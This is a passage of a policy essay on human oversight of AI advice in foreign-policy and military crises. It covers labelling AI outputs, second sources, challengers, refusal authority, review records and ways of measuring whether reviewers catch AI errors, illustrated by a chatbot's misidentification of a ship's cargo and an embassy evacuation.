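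The office has to classify AI outputs by how they are used rather than by which software produced them. A machine translation is routine, for example, but if a sentence in it becomes the reason for a strike, somebody must move it to a higher class. Benjamin Zala makes a related recommendation in Erskine's report. He wants governments to assess the risks of AI in early warning as well as in nuclear launch orders, and to limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for.

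A useful label identifies the claim, the program, the original source and the person who checked it. For the embassy, it might read "15 per cent chance of closure; forecasting program; flight data and local radio; fuel supply not checked." Knowing that the fuel supply had not been checked would help the minister more than another page of analysis. The research on clickable sources supports this kind of labelling, but staff would soon stop reading a label that said only "AI-assisted", as they do with the reminder. If it appeared on every paragraph, readers could not tell from it whether AI had corrected a comma or invented a fact.

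Labels also depend on what suppliers disclose. Ashley Deeks recommends contracts that let a defence department see an AI system's data, training and limitations. Without such terms, an office may be able to name the program behind a claim but not describe the data or training the program was based on.

#### A first judgement and a second source

The official who writes the first assessment should record a view, a level of confidence and the fact most likely to change that view. In Erskine's report, Jenny Davis argues for "experts-in-the-loop", senior people who know the subject rather than technicians who know the software. The mammogram results fit this preference, since experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions. If nobody in the ministry knows much about the subject, the recorded view will be a weak guess, and its author may then cling to it.

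The official also needs to look beyond what the program selected. In the embassy case, reading a random sample of 50 of the 3,970 discarded items would show whether the filter often discards useful material, but would have only about a one in eighty chance of including the fuel report. The official is more likely to find the missing fact by working out what an evacuation needs, then calling someone who knows whether the airport has it.

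That telephone call also serves as the second source. Staff cannot confirm every fact, so they should confirm those that would reverse the decision if false. A second chatbot does not count as confirmation, and neither do two newspapers that copied the same news agency. Confirmation is risky in secret work, since asking a port about a ship may warn the owner.

#### Advocates and refusals

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system of "multiple advocacy" for American presidents. Officials with different views would debate in front of the president, and a neutral "custodian" would make sure the weaker side had enough information, staff and access to be heard. George also thought the debate needed adequate time. The advocates would believe in their positions, unlike a devil's advocate, whose colleagues have an excuse to discount the argument because it was assigned.

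If every advocate prepares with the same chatbot, the custodian also has to give at least one side evidence the chatbot has not filtered. For the embassy, this could mean asking the consul in the south to argue for driving there.

Multiple advocacy takes up many senior people's time, so a small ministry may have to settle for one assigned challenger. Yee-Kuang Heng recommends a permanent "challenge function" for AI-enabled intelligence, set up before a crisis. Israel's military intelligence created a unit to dispute prevailing assessments after the surprise attack of 1973. It still had such a unit when Hamas surprised the country in October 2023, so having a challenger does not guarantee that anyone will act on the challenge.

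The official who may refuse an AI recommendation should be named and have a deputy. A refusal should stop the action until an identified superior overrules it in writing. Other offices that plan to act on the same recommendation must be told of the refusal, or they may go ahead. Requiring reasons only for refusals discourages officials from refusing, as Jovchevski and colleagues warn, so the form should ask for two sentences of reasons for either decision.

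#### Time and records

A minimum review time helps only if reviewers can finish their checks within it. An office that receives more items than its reviewers can properly check should slow the program down or add reviewers. Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis warn that cutting the time for checks instead could build automation bias into a state's procedures.

The direct evidence for waiting is modest. In *To Trust or to Think*, a 30-second wait worked about as well as the other forcing measures. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) studied extra time as a remedy for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen. Neither study tested anything much like waiting an hour for a phone call from an airport. The stronger argument for waiting is the practical one that someone with only twenty seconds has no time for the phone call.

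The record should contain the questions put to the AI, its answers, the version of the model, the first human assessment, any refusal and the reasons for the final choice. It should also include abandoned questions, so that an inquiry can see whether a minister kept rephrasing a question until the AI gave a convenient answer. Deeks recommends transparent reviews after AI errors, modelled on the reviews that follow civilian casualties. Records can show what people knew and when, without relying on their memories, although they cannot explain an opaque model's output.

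### The people between developers and leaders

Somebody has to maintain the labels, explain the program's limits to a new minister and notice when a supplier's update changes the program's answers. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call these people "integrators". They connect developers, who may know little about war, with leaders, who may know little about software. In the embassy case, an integrator should tell the crisis desk that nobody has tested the program on mutinies, and tell the developers that the desk needs to search the discarded items.

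Integrators are in a weak position to do this, because a minister can overrule them and a ministry that hires them as outside consultants can dismiss them. They also can't run ordinary product tests, in which thousands of users try two versions of a screen, because their users are a handful of leaders who leave office after a few years. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory induction training, minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities and regular facilitated discussions with users. They also want leaders to consider in advance what to do if the AI contradicts an overwhelming consensus in their team.

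In Erskine's report, Mitja Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body with members from law, ethics, technology, civil society and government. It would advise the people deciding on the use of force but could not block their decisions. It could also run the tests described below, since the office that bought the program has an interest in the program passing them. Its members would need security clearances and access to real files, and a government might well refuse both.

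### How to measure whether oversight works

Managers can easily count how often staff override a program, but that count alone proves nothing. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override 20 of them:

| Office | Program's wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
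| C | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |

All three offices override 2 per cent of recommendations. Office A's oversight is perfect, while Office B would make half as many mistakes if it accepted every recommendation. All of Office C's overrides were correct, but it missed nine out of ten errors. To tell these offices apart, an auditor has to examine the recommendations that staff accepted as well as those they rejected.

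For this purpose, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* measures how often people follow advice that differs from their first answer, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong. It then divides the first rate by the second. A ratio of 1 means that people are not telling right advice from wrong. The knee radiologists would score about 1.7, which looks respectable, although they rejected most of the right advice. An office should therefore publish both rates as well as the ratio.

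Planted errors show how many mistakes staff catch, because the tester knows where the errors are. Airport scanners already test staff this way by projecting images of weapons onto pictures of passengers' bags. A ministry could plant altered recommendations in old cases. It should also plant surprising recommendations that are right, or reviewers will learn to pass the test by rejecting anything odd. To test whether staff notice omissions, it could remove an important report or option and see whether anybody asks for it.

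Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who catches 6 of 10 planted errors might have a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. A ministry should also keep planted reports inside a closed exercise, because a false report that reached ordinary channels could do real harm.

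Comparing officials' first judgements, made before they see a program's advice, with their final ones shows whose answer prevailed. Suppose officials and the program disagree in 50 cases, and the final decision follows the program in 48. The program has in effect decided those 48 cases, even if officials formally made the decisions. That may be a good result if the program was right in 47 of them, but an alarming one if it was right in only 25. If final judgements never differ from first ones, as was nearly true of the veterinary radiologists, the ministry is paying for advice that has no effect on its decisions.

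These measures cannot show whether a decision to go to war was a good one, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, as Müller and colleagues also point out. A ministry can still test parts of the process, such as whether its staff correctly identify cargoes, troop movements or the current use of a building. Poor results would be a reason to doubt the assessment given to the cabinet, although good results would not prove that the cabinet chose wisely.

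### The Chinese ship under this arrangement

When US forces nearly boarded the Chinese ship, staff would probably have had the best chance of catching the error by confirming the cargo from a source the chatbot had not used. They could have consulted port records, asked an ally or had a second analyst read the manifest without seeing the chatbot's answer. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it is uncertain whether any of these checks would have settled the matter in time.

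Labelling would have taken less effort and could have worked earlier. If the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo and that nobody had checked it, its first reader would have had a reason to call the analyst. But the analyst used AI again to put the finding into standard form, and a label added by hand could easily have been lost at that step, so the reporting software would have to attach it automatically.

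Sorting would probably not have stopped the analyst, because asking about a manifest looks like routine work. But it should have caught the report later, when an officer first proposed to board a Chinese ship in wartime. A challenger could have asked what ordinary goods might fit the same description. Some authority to refuse evidently existed, since officials called the operation off.

A proper record would show what the analyst typed, how officials found the error and how long they had. These details determine what the military should fix, but none of them are public.

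### When there is no time

One objection is that eight steps take too long in a crisis. Osonde Osoba raises a serious version of it in Erskine's report, where he imagines a slow review process weakening deterrence by lengthening the time a state needs to respond. If an adversary knows that a state takes two days to verify a warning, it may try to complete an attack within one day.

Many crises allow more time than the people in them first assume. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. His advisers at first preferred air strikes, but during those six days they moved to the blockade, which they could tighten or lift.

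Whether to wait depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a ship identified as carrying weapons parts is harmless, and a check would catch 80 per cent of such errors. Boarding a harmless ship does 100 units of harm, and losing one that carries weapons parts does 30. The check prevents 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 units of harm on average. The average harm from the delay is 0.9 × 30 = 27 units multiplied by the chance that the ship escapes because of it. Checking is therefore worthwhile unless it adds more than about 30 percentage points to the chance of losing the ship, assuming that it does not wrongly clear a ship carrying weapons parts. The navy could make escape less likely by following the ship while analysts check.

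A shortened version of the arrangement can be carried out in one evening. On the night of the mutiny, one officer could have telephoned the airport's fuel supplier while another, who had not seen the chatbot's memo, listed every way out of the city. Half an hour of this work might have produced both the missing report and the road south. The ministry would have needed to choose those officers and have the supplier's number on file before the mutiny began.

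If a warning leaves only minutes to respond, a government has to decide in peacetime which actions the warning may trigger. Zala suggests research on using AI to calculate evasive manoeuvres. If the warning is false, a ship that has turned away can return to its course, whereas it could not take back a shot.
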